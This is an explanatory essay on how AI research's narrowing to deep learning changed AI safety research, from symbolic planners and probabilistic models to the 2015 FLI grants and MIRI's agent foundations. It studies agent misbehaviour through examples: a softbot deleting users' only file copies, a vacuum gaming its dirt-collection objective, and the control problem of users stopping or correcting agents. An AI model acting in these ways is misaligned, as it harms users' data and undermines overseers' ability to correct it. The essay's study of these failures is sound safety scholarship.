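# How the narrowing of AI to deep learning changed AI safety research

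## What counted as AI before deep learning, and how far research narrowed

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm, including harm its designers did not want or foresee. In the 1990s, when some researchers were already working on this problem, "artificial intelligence" covered several different ways of building machines that behave sensibly. Some programs reasoned with logic, some calculated with probabilities, and some were neural networks, which learn from examples. Since about 2012, most of the field has moved to deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data so that they learn their behaviour instead of having programmers write it by hand.

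As the field changed, safety research came to consist mostly of experiments on trained networks, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Older lines of work now make up a smaller share of safety research, have shifted to different subjects or have moved elsewhere. They include agent foundations (mathematical research on idealised agents, without assumptions about how they will be built), formal verification (proofs that a system meets a stated requirement) and probabilistic programming (writing a model of the world as a program with random choices and using a general algorithm to infer the unknowns). Whether this was a loss depends partly on what the older methods had to offer and partly on how much AI research as a whole narrowed.

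### One robot, built three ways

Take a robot that has to cross a living room without breaking anything.

In symbolic AI, the designer builds the robot's abilities from explicit facts, rules, logic and search. The designer represents the floor as a grid and records that a vase stands on a certain square and that vases are fragile. A rule forbids any move into a square next to a fragile object. A search program then tries sequences of moves until it finds one that reaches the door without breaking a rule. The designer can read all of this and trace why the robot turned left at the lamp. The designer can also prove that, if the search program accepts only moves that the rule allows, no plan it returns will bring the robot next to a listed fragile object, whatever the room.

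The proof accounts only for the listed facts. If someone leaves a wine glass on the floor and nobody adds it to the facts, the glass breaks even though the proof is valid. Real systems failed in this way. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, recounts how a medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had encoded the link between sex and those diseases. Search was also difficult because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the task, so methods that did well on puzzles rarely worked on larger problems.

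A probabilistic model gives the robot probabilities instead of definite facts. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 10% chance to something lying on the rug. Its camera detects an object in 90% of the cases where there is one, and falsely detects one in 5% of the cases where there is none. If the camera detects an object, Bayes' rule raises the chance that something is there to 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), or two thirds, so the robot goes around. The designer can inspect the assumptions (the 10% and the camera's error rates) and look up the probability the robot assigns to an object being at any spot on the floor. The designer can also prove a weaker kind of guarantee, for example that the chance of a collision on the chosen path stays below one in a thousand if the numbers are right. The guarantee no longer holds if the numbers are wrong, for instance because the camera does worse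 in evening light.

A neural network takes the camera image as input and outputs wheel speeds. In between are layers of simple units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The designer runs the robot through many thousands of rooms, probably simulated ones, and scores each crossing. An algorithm then makes small adjustments to the weights to raise the scores. Nobody tells the robot what a vase is. The main attraction of the method is that the robot may well cope with the wine glass, and with a toy that no designer would have thought to list.

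The designer can look at every weight in the network, but there may be millions of them, and no single one stands for "vase". Interpretability research tries to overcome this by explaining a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Proof is also hard, though researchers can prove limited facts about small networks, for example that a slight change in brightness will not alter the output. The designer mostly relies on testing. If the robot breaks something in 3 of 10,000 test rooms, the designer can estimate fairly well how often it will do so in similar rooms, but much less well in different ones.

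This example illustrates three common terms in the safety literature. A specification is the precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as the rule about squares next to fragile objects. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Alignment is the broader aim of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A system can meet its specification without doing what they intend. A robot that never leaves its starting square satisfies "break nothing" but is useless, and if the specification also says "reach the door", the robot may still shove the dog aside. Someone has to turn the intention into a specification, and a proof cannot do that, however the robot works inside. With a neural network, the designer would also have to define "fragile object nearby" in terms of pixels before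 there was anything to prove.

### How one method pulled ahead

People who say that AI research has narrowed may mean that researchers use fewer methods, that fewer institutions do the work, or that the word "AI" now refers to less than it did. One of these can happen without the others. For example, many universities could do AI research but all train neural networks, or the field could stop calling logic "AI" while logicians continued the same work under another name. The evidence on methods is by far the best.

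Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a neural network in the 1950s, but the symbolic approach had most of the funding and prestige for the next three decades. It lost them in the late 1980s, after companies had oversold expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions from hand-written facts using if-then rules. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from across the field's history, argue that the decisive change was in how researchers judged progress. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA (the research agency of the US military), proposed a contest for speech recognition funding. The grant would go to whoever correctly transcribed the most words from recordings that were new to every system. The first contest, in 1987, compared a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University with a probabilistic one from the company BBN. The probabilistic system won narrowly that year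 and easily the next, so rule-based systems first lost to probabilistic ones a quarter of a century before deep learning.

Such contests grew into the modern benchmark, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks down into a learning problem, a standard dataset with separate parts for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. For about 25 years, researchers used benchmarks and still pursued a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at different times. Koch and Peterson explain that researchers judged methods on more than their leaderboard scores, so a slightly less accurate method could still be valued. For instance, papers commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed which methods learned well from little data, and the theory of the time favored simple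 models and efficient computation.

In 2012 a network named AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a huge margin. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but it ran on graphics chips, which let it have 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000, and it trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures. Rival methods could not make the same use of chips and data. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks discouraged variety from then on, because if only a top score gets a paper published, the safest course is to tweak the current best system.

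The history's account of how benchmarks narrowed research is persuasive, but benchmarks had existed since 1987 without producing a single dominant method. Chips and data must therefore explain much of the narrowing, as the two historians also say. It is also fair to ask whether researchers should have resisted it. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in a 2017 prize speech, Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, replied that ignoring methods that work because nobody yet understands them is like looking for lost keys under the street light.

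The same history includes a count of 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, sorted by keywords for five approaches. The number of deep learning papers rises sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stay roughly level. Koch and Peterson write that the others "effectively faded away", which slightly overstates what their chart shows. Their share fell because the field around them grew exponentially. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that since 2012 the share of AI papers about deep learning has quadrupled and the share using statistical methods has halved.

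Symbolic AI was in decline well before deep learning took over. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) grouped 257,000 papers from 1990 to early 2022 into themes and tracked the themes over seven periods. Expert systems declined in every period, including 1990–94. Reasoning, a theme that included logic programming and multi-agent systems, was central from 1995 to 2004 and then dropped out, while deep learning first appeared in 2010–14. The method is coarse because it returns only six to nine themes per period, so a theme can disappear just by falling below the cutoff. Still, deep learning seems to have mainly displaced a mixed, largely statistical field that had already pushed symbolic AI aside.

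### Did diversity fall, or only stop growing?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020, last revised in January 2022) is the best-known attempt to measure the narrowing of the field as a whole. It measures thematic diversity, meaning how evenly research is spread over topics and how different those topics are from one another.

They started from 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a site where researchers share their work without waiting for peer review. About 89,000 of these carried one of four labels: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, or machine learning under either computer science or statistics. To find AI papers without these labels, the team looked for abstracts with unusually many terms typical of papers that had them. The topic model topSBM then linked words that occur together in abstracts and split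 the resulting network into clusters. Each cluster is a topic, and each paper is a mixture of topics. The model found 750 topics, and the team discarded 193 of them as generic or unreadable.

They used three families of measures. Balance looks only at how evenly papers spread over topics. The Weitzman measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, looks only at how far apart the topics are, however few papers each has. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two:

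$$D = \sum_{i<j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of research on topic $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is small if they often appear in the same papers. The sum counts each pair of topics once.

An invented field with three topics shows how the measure behaves. Image recognition and machine translation are 0.2 apart, since both use neural networks, and logical planning is 0.8 from each of them. The table also gives the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration. It is the sum of the topics' squared shares, so a higher value means the shares are less even.

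| Images / translation / planning | Herfindahl index | Rao-Stirling diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 45% / 45% / 10% | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 10% / 45% / 45% | 0.42 | 0.21 |

In the second row planning has shrunk, and diversity drops by almost half. In the third row image recognition has shrunk by the same amount, leaving the field just as concentrated, but diversity barely changes because translation provides most of what image recognition added. The Weitzman measure would be the same in all three rows. The combined index is the one to use for a question like whether AI research lost its non-neural traditions.

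On arXiv, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and then went flat from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a wider definition of AI based on citations, with a different topic model, and with a sample of 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. The pattern was much the same each time, though some versions showed a decline at the end. They conclude that diversity has stagnated and "perhaps even started to decline".

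The rise in diversity before 2017 may also be partly an artifact of who posted on arXiv. Of the AI papers in the collection, 94% date from after 2012, and more kinds of AI researchers may have started posting there over time. Sampling equal numbers of papers from each year does not correct for this.

A newer study supports the suspicion. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) sorted 494,311 papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals, published from 1990 to 2021, into 150 topics and measured inequality between the topics with the Gini coefficient. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose, so balance was getting worse in the established journals and conferences while it was improving on arXiv. The difference in sources probably explains this conflict, since both measures concern evenness. The journals and conferences are the better guide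 to the long run because they cover the whole period and do not depend on who had started using arXiv. They show a real fall in evenness, but they do not show how far apart the topics are. The field was not perfectly varied before the fall either, since its largest topic in the early 1990s was the multilayer perceptron, a type of neural network.

Text-based measures can also mislead when papers share stock phrases. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that papers in the health and life sciences had grown markedly more alike after 2022. Much of the effect disappeared once the analysis left out 105 stock phrases, because the papers had grown alike more in format than in subject.

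The main source for the years since 2021 is *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, June 2026), which covers 80,814 papers at five large conferences from 2017 to 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword, under 4% of the total. In 2025, 3,720 did, or about 19%. The number of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, grew almost ninefold over the whole period, but the conferences grew about as fast, so its share stayed near 6%.

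The concentration is clearest at ACL, the main conference on language processing. The five largest topics there take a growing share of papers, and older specialities, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to, have levelled off or shrunk. Machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, while the conference nearly tripled in size. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, language models also became the top topic, but there were still many papers on established subjects such as optimisation. Khanbayov and Kurban describe consolidation, but they compute no index of diversity, and some of the change they count must be relabelling, since a translation paper written in 2025 may well list "large language model" as its keyword. Their data also begin in 2017, when deep learning already dominated, so they document a second narrowing, within deep learning,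 towards one kind of network.

None of these studies settles whether narrowing is bad, and nobody has measured whether its harms outweigh its benefits. Klinger and colleagues argue that a varied field has alternatives if the dominant method turns out to have a serious flaw, can serve uses where data are scarce, and has more ideas to combine. They give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining deep learning with tree search, an older technique. But the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay that summarises the study for policymakers, acknowledges that concentration might just be efficient, because fewer people waste effort on dead ends.

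### Who does the research

Training large networks takes expensive computing power. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treated the sudden usefulness of graphics chips after 2012 as an unplanned shock and compared who published before and after it. They used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, according to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022). They found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground in AI, while hundreds of middle- and lower-ranking universities lost it. After analyzing the papers' text, they concluded that unequal access to computing power was part of the reason, and they called the gap the "compute divide".

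By Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent a little over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

Companies account for around 10% of the institutional participation in AI papers on arXiv, ten times their share in other fields, and their share in AI nearly doubled over the 2010s. The 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of AI papers there between 2015 and 2019, but to a somewhat smaller share by 2020 because everyone else's output was growing faster. Universities could still be losing ground at prestigious conferences, which have limited room, while posting more and more papers on arXiv, which has no such limit.

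When Klinger and colleagues drew equal samples of papers with and without company authors, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, search and the hardware for large-scale training, and did less on symbolic methods, statistical learning outside deep learning, ethics and health. The evidence is weaker at the level of single organisations. The team compared 188 organisations over three years, allowing for how much each one published. Most of the estimates suggest that companies are narrower, but only 5 of the 18 are statistically significant at the usual level (a t-value beyond 1.96). The significance stars in the published table are unreliable, since they appear even beside a t-value of 0.15. The OECD essay repeats the result without mentioning that most of the estimates are not significant.

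Universities also vary considerably in how narrow their research is. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon are among the narrowest organisations in the data, along with Google and Microsoft, and elite American universities like these are also the companies' most frequent partners. About 60% of company papers have a university co-author. Papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as others, even after controlling for topic and year, so companies probably influence what the field studies more than their share of papers would suggest. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that this influence is a guess, because they did not test whether researchers who cite or work with companies then change what they study.

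### What the word "AI" covers

The evidence about what "artificial intelligence" has meant is mostly testimony, with hardly any measurement. According to Koch and Peterson, the founders of the field never agreed on a meaning, from their first workshop in 1956 onwards. The speech researcher John Makhoul told them that the term became "a dirty word" after the collapse of the late 1980s, which gave people who worked on speech or vision reason to describe their work as something else. Benchmarks then provided a working definition of AI that avoided philosophical questions, by counting as AI whatever raised the score on a useful task. No study described here tracks how usage changed after that, so the claim that "AI" has come to mean deep learning rests on impressions.

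The impressions have some basis, and they matter for the numbers above because anyone counting AI papers must first decide what an AI paper is. Khanbayov and Kurban selected five "premier" AI conferences, three on machine learning, one on language and one on vision. They left out AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, but mention it as a possible later addition. Belfiore and colleagues searched for papers containing "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "data science", which would miss a 1995 paper on theorem proving that used none of those phrases. On arXiv, by contrast, symbolic work fits best in the category named "Artificial Intelligence", and most deep learning is filed under machine learning, vision or language.

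Definitions like these can make a field look narrower than it is, or hide a narrowing that took place. If planning researchers stop calling their subject AI and publish at their own conferences, a count by venue will show a decline in planning even though nobody has stopped working on it. A count that never included those conferences would also miss any real decline in the work published there. Formal verification is especially easy to miscount because much of the work appears at conferences on programming languages and software engineering, where it was never classified as AI.

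## Safety research while AI still meant many methods, 1994 to 2015

Planning was an established branch of AI in 1994, and one of the first technical papers on AI safety was about planning programs. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington asked how a real program could obey something like Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They worked on "softbots", software agents that carry out a user's orders by planning a series of computer commands. In one of their examples, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting documents that exist nowhere else.

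### Conditions a planner must not disturb

Like the symbolic version of the living-room robot, this planner uses a written list of each action's effects to search for a sequence of actions that reaches its goal. The goal "disk use below 90%" doesn't protect anybody's files, so Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two kinds of condition that apply whatever the goal is.

The stronger kind, which they called "dont-disturb", protects something at every step of the plan. Let $W_0$ be the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after the $j$-th of $n$ actions. A plan respects the condition $C$ if

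$$C \text{ true in } W_0 \;\Rightarrow\; C \text{ true in } W_j \text{ for every } j = 1, \dots, n$$

For the softbot, $C$ is "this file still exists or is on tape", applied to each file separately. The condition forbids only new damage, so the softbot need not recover a file that was already lost when the order came in. No set of such conditions can be contradictory, because an agent that does nothing causes no new damage and so satisfies all of them.

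The weaker kind of condition, "restore", applies only at the end of the plan. If a softbot uncompresses old mail to search it, the softbot should compress the mail again afterwards, but it may leave a file uncompressed if it cannot otherwise carry out the user's order. Orders therefore rank below dont-disturb conditions and above restore conditions.

Suppose the planner is considering a command that deletes a file named paper.tex. Before adding the command to the plan, the planner checks each of its effects against each dont-disturb condition. Deletion makes "still exists" false, so it violates the condition unless the file is on tape. The planner has four possible responses, but two don't apply here. It could ignore the conflict if the file had already been gone at the start, and if the command deleted files only in certain circumstances, it could prevent those circumstances. The planner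 can still add an earlier step that copies paper.tex to tape, or drop the command and look for another way to free space. If the planner finds no safe way to free space, the softbot should refuse the order.

The check takes little computation, because the work for each new action grows only with the number of its effects times the size of the condition. Weld and Etzioni had considered scoring every outcome by how good it was, which would have let the softbot weigh a small harm against a large benefit, but a planner looking for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan. Their method cannot make such trade-offs. They admitted that it did not deal well with tasks that must use up resources, such as the eggs in an omelette.

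All of this requires a plan that a program can read step by step and a correct list of what each step does. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the softbot knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nobody else changes anything while it works, and that every action has exactly its listed effects. If the tape drive fails without reporting an error, the planner still records paper.tex as backed up and deletes the only copy, because the plan is safe according to its description of the world. They presented the method as an illustration and listed relaxing these assumptions as the most important open problem. They also had doubts about the other half of Asimov's rule, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. They guessed that an agent that kept stepping in to protect users from themselves would be "extremely annoying".

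### Checking again after the agent learns

Weld and Etzioni's softbot does not learn. If an agent changes its plans after its designers have checked them, the check may no longer hold. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), by Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory, addressed this problem as an explicit answer to Weld and Etzioni's "call to arms". Its running example is a planetary mission in which a far rover collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander that sends data to Earth.

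Each machine's plan is a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states such as "collecting" and "delivering" with arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. Gordon checked two kinds of rule. One kind forbids something, for example the second rover delivering while the lander is transmitting. The other requires one event to eventually follow another, for example the lander receiving at some point after the far rover has delivered. A model checker, a program that searches every state the combined plan can reach, either confirms a rule or returns a counterexample. The three machines have only 12 combinations of states, yet Gordon remarks that most readers could not tell by looking whether the rules hold. The number of combinations multiplies with every machine added, so checking from scratch after each change soon becomes slow.

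Gordon showed that some changes to a plan need no new check. For example, the lander might delete "transmit" from its plan after its transmitter breaks. Gordon treats a plan as the set of all action sequences it permits, and deleting an action can only shrink this set. The original check established that the rules hold for every sequence in the larger set, so they also hold for every sequence in the smaller one. This includes rules that something must eventually happen, even though the plan has lost a step. The new plan may still be useless, because a plan that permits no sequences passes every check. The learner must therefore also test that some sequence remains, and Gordon left an efficient test for this to later work.

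Other changes are safe for only one kind of rule. If the second rover gets stuck at the lander, it can change the shared plan so that it stays there instead of moving on. This makes no new action possible, so every "never" rule still holds. But the rover may now wait forever, so an "eventually" rule can fail. Adding an action can break either kind of rule and always requires a new check.

For those cases Gordon wrote faster checkers that look only at the part of the plan affected by the change. In tests with three agents of 45 states each, a full recheck of "eventually" rules after one type of change took 48 minutes on average, while her fastest method took a few millionths of a second. Half of the fast method's predictions on these plans were false alarms. Gordon argued that the false alarms hardly matter, because an agent can try many alternative changes in the time one full check would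 take. The speedup mattered less for "never" rules, because a full recheck after the same type of change took only a fifth of a second. The method did not cover plans with probabilities or rules with deadlines.

Gordon's guarantees depend on learning that consists of small, named edits to a readable plan. With a neural network, a designer has no general way to tell whether a change to the weights only removes behaviour or also adds some. Her argument about shrinking sets is still valid for neural networks, but designers can rarely use it.

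Both papers dealt with fairly modest machines. A separate discussion, about machines more intelligent than people, developed mostly outside university AI departments. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) describes it as speculative until about 2000 and then largely theoretical until 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it wide attention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000, was part of this discussion. In 2015, the two discussions came together in one research agenda.

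### The 2015 letter and its research priorities

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. An open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) followed. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015), a notice dated 11 January from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports over 70 initial signatories. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Weld, Etzioni, Yudkowsky and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

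Despite those three signatures, the letter does not contain the terms "deep learning" or "neural network". It describes the AI of the previous 20 years as building agents that make good decisions, using probability, decision theory and statistical learning. The accompanying document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted under the same title, divides technical safety work into verification, validity, security and control. For the softbot, verification would mean proving that its planner respects the backup condition, and validity would mean that the condition captures what the user cares about. Security would mean that nobody can tamper with the softbot, and control would mean that the user can still stop or correct it once it is running.

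The document describes in general terms how verification relates to validity. A proof about an agent establishes that if the environment satisfies assumptions $\varphi$, the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$. The agent can still do harm if $\varphi$ is false, as with the broken tape drive, or if $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. In its example of a wrong requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. A proof cannot catch such a mistake, since "beneficial" has no formal definition.

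Russell and colleagues wanted AI to be robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". They thought verification was most promising for agents made of separate modules, such as a model of the world, a set of goals and a rule for choosing actions, because a designer could prove facts about each module and then combine them. They were less hopeful about agents that learn, since the available theory gave guarantees mostly for simple settings and even there required impractically large amounts of data. Their paper covers verification of neural networks in half a sentence with three references. For the longer term, they raised the problem of systems that rewrite themselves. A result of Kurt Gödel's limits how far such a system can use proof to verify its successor.

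### The grants of July 2015

Elon Musk responded to the letter by pledging $10 million for research. Tegmark (2015) announced the first grants on 1 July in *And the winners are…*. Reviewers had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 applicants to share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy provided $1,186,000 of this. It was for years the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

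The 37 grants comprise 32 research projects, one policy centre and four grants for conferences and education. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes a summary of each, so they can be sorted by method. A project counts as technical here if the applicants propose to build or formally analyse an AI system or a model of one. Each technical project goes under the method that the applicants mainly propose to develop or study. If they combine two, it goes under the one meant to make the system safe. Eight of the 32 projects are not technical, and cover subjects such as liability law, autonomous weapons, taxation and forecasting. The other 24 divide as follows.

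| Main method | Projects | Project leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, planning, program synthesis and formal proof | 6 | Aiken, Kumar, Ouyang, Platzer, Rossi, Weld |
| Statistical learning not tied to neural networks | 4 | Dietterich, Liang, Rubinstein, Ziebart |
| Game theory and models of many interacting agents | 4 | Conitzer, Parkes, Weller, Wellman |
| Probabilistic reasoning and inference of human preferences | 3 | Ermon, Evans, Russell |
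| Neural networks | 3 | Herd, Li, Sotala |
| Theory of agents without a particular design | 2 | Christiano, Fallenstein (MIRI) |
| Other | 2 | Steunebrink, Veloso |

Several placements are debatable. Alex Aiken's project, which aimed to prove that programs for probabilistic inference are correct, would fit equally well in the fourth row. The count for neural networks is more certain, but if anything it is too high, because it includes Seth Herd's project, which uses a neural network to model motivation in the brain. The other two projects are about deep learning itself. Fuxin Li proposed to study why tiny changes to an image can fool a deep network, and to estimate when the network's answers can be trusted. Kaj Sotala wanted to find out whether deep networks could learn moral concepts the way people do.

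The table counts every grant equally, whatever its size, so the money may have been spread differently. The policy centre, at Oxford and Cambridge, was to get $1.5 million, and the four conference and education grants a total of $448,807. That leaves roughly $5 million for the 32 research projects, or about $160,000 each. One of the conference grants, $69,000 for a summit on AI and the future of work, went to Moshe Vardi, who had helped invent the general model-checking method that Gordon used.

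Only three of the 24 projects involved deep learning, a small number three years after AlexNet, but the reviewers did not necessarily dislike the method. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy called deep learning "somewhat under-represented" and offered a possible reason. The organisers had told finalists that proposals below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy did not get to ask those applicants why. If small budgets did put off deep learning groups, the portfolio reflects who found a modest grant worth applying for as well as what people thought safety required.

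Open Philanthropy welcomed the variety because its staff thought it too early to predict which lines of research would matter once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous. They had hoped the grants would widen the range of approaches. Some of the funded researchers disagreed with one another. Ramana Kumar planned to build toy agents that use proofs to decide whether a change to themselves is safe. Bas Steunebrink argued that such proofs rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into logical paradoxes, and proposed that a machine should make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supports. André Platzer had already used formal proof on a real product, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but he conceded that this took considerable effort and asked for money to make it easier.

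### Unknown unknowns

Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that early AI research dealt with "known knowns", problems such as chess in which the program has complete information. From the 1980s, researchers used probability to handle "known unknowns", where the program has a list of possibilities but does not know which is true. His own project was about "unknown unknowns", things the designers had not anticipated.

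Weld and Etzioni's softbot operates in a world of known knowns. For the living-room robot, a possible object on the rug is a known unknown, and the wine glass that nobody listed is an unknown unknown. Dietterich's planned system would first make sure that its actions avoid unsafe outcomes and only then pursue its goal, the same order of priority as in the 1994 paper. But nobody can list in advance the conditions that an unforeseen object might upset, so the system would have to notice anything unfamiliar, act cautiously and ask a person for help.

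At least three other teams wanted to solve versions of this problem. Percy Liang pointed out that most learning systems keep making predictions even when the input is nothing like what they were built for. Brian Ziebart observed that standard methods often become more confident in unfamiliar situations, when they should become less confident. He proposed assuming the worst case consistent with past data. Li wanted a robot to avoid dangerous manoeuvres when its deep network was uncertain about its input. Because the problem arises in both statistical models and neural networks, work on it could continue when the field changed methods.

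Weld also received a grant, 21 years after the softbot paper. He made much the same complaint as before, that planning programs had no understanding of harm and could not tell good side effects from bad ones. But the technology had changed. In his proposal he mentioned self-driving cars and programs that learn to play Atari games, and called for better reinforcement learning as well as better planning.

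### What the grants produced

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme about a year and a half after the projects began. The Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers resulting from the grants, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. Daniel Dewey, by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Another eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, who would probably have done similar work anyway.

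These judgements are weak evidence because Dewey had helped to run the grant round and draft the priorities document and, as the review acknowledges, had not examined the projects in depth. The review also does not name most projects, to protect their reputations, so readers cannot tell whether the logicians, the statisticians or the neural network researchers made better use of the money. Many projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

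The programme may have had more effect on other funders. Stuart Russell persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected, without direct evidence, that the programme had also encouraged a DARPA programme on explainable AI.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some applicants were calling their work safety research when they would have done it anyway. To the extent that this happened, the range of methods in the 2015 grants reflects what university AI researchers were already doing more than any careful judgment about what safety needed. Grants chosen this way would tend to cover fewer methods as university research narrowed, even if no funder decided against funding work on logic or planning.

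## Agent foundations: a theory of safe agents without a chosen architecture, 2013 to 2016

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave one of its grants to MIRI, which since about 2013 had been studying agents without assuming a particular design. In its early years MIRI meant to build a safe advanced AI itself. Burden and colleagues write that it later moved to studying the safety problems such a system would pose, though they could not determine when.

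MIRI announced its research programme on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein listed six topics. Four concern agents that reliably pursue their goals: how an agent models a world it is part of, how it makes decisions, how it reasons about facts it has not had time to work out, and how it judges agents smarter than itself. The other two are agents that accept correction and agents that learn what people value. MIRI later retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which gave this line of research its name. It also issued a supporting paper on each topic.

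### Why theory came first

Soares and Fallenstein started from the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program's design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this design. Soares and Fallenstein expected a system smarter than people to find many more unexpected solutions, some of them catastrophic, so its builders would need to understand why it should work as well as test it.

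They divided that understanding into an exact account of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until somebody has a design, but MIRI could work on the account of the problem without guessing how people would eventually build advanced AI.

Nate Soares described in an essay for MIRI how it chose its problems. He asked what researchers would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". His main example is a computer the size of Jupiter with one goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, a programmer could already solve some problems by brute force. For example, a sealed, indestructible box might show pictures, ask questions about them and score the answers. A program could try every possible hypothesis about the box, discard those that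 had made wrong predictions, and give the answers that the simplest remaining hypotheses predicted would score best.

The same program would not make diamonds. It treats each hypothesis as a black box that predicts a score, and the outside world provides no score for diamond. The program would have to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms and estimate how many are bonded as diamond. It would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this even with unlimited computing power, which suggested to him that some basic ideas were missing.

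He sorted open problems in AI accordingly. Researchers could solve some in principle but not yet in practice, and he saw deep learning as a powerful tool for making these feasible. MIRI worked on problems that nobody yet knew how to solve, even in principle. It chose those that mathematicians could make progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research would probably neglect, and that people could not safely leave to a machine. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification crucial but left it out, mainly because an active community was already working on it.

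Soares argued from history that such work pays off. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation before computers existed.

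Soares's examples are all successes, so they do not show how often such attempts fail. Chess also has written rules and a definite way to win, whereas part of MIRI's problem was that nobody could define the goal. Soares thought neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory, but he expected they would have struggled to make their systems reliable.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in MIRI's work wrote, raised other objections. One commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful safety theory before the capabilities existed, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Another, responding to *MIRI's Approach*, suggested that imagining unlimited computing power might make the problem harder, because an agent with that much power would predict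 every branch of the far future, and its designers would need a goal that made sense in all of them.

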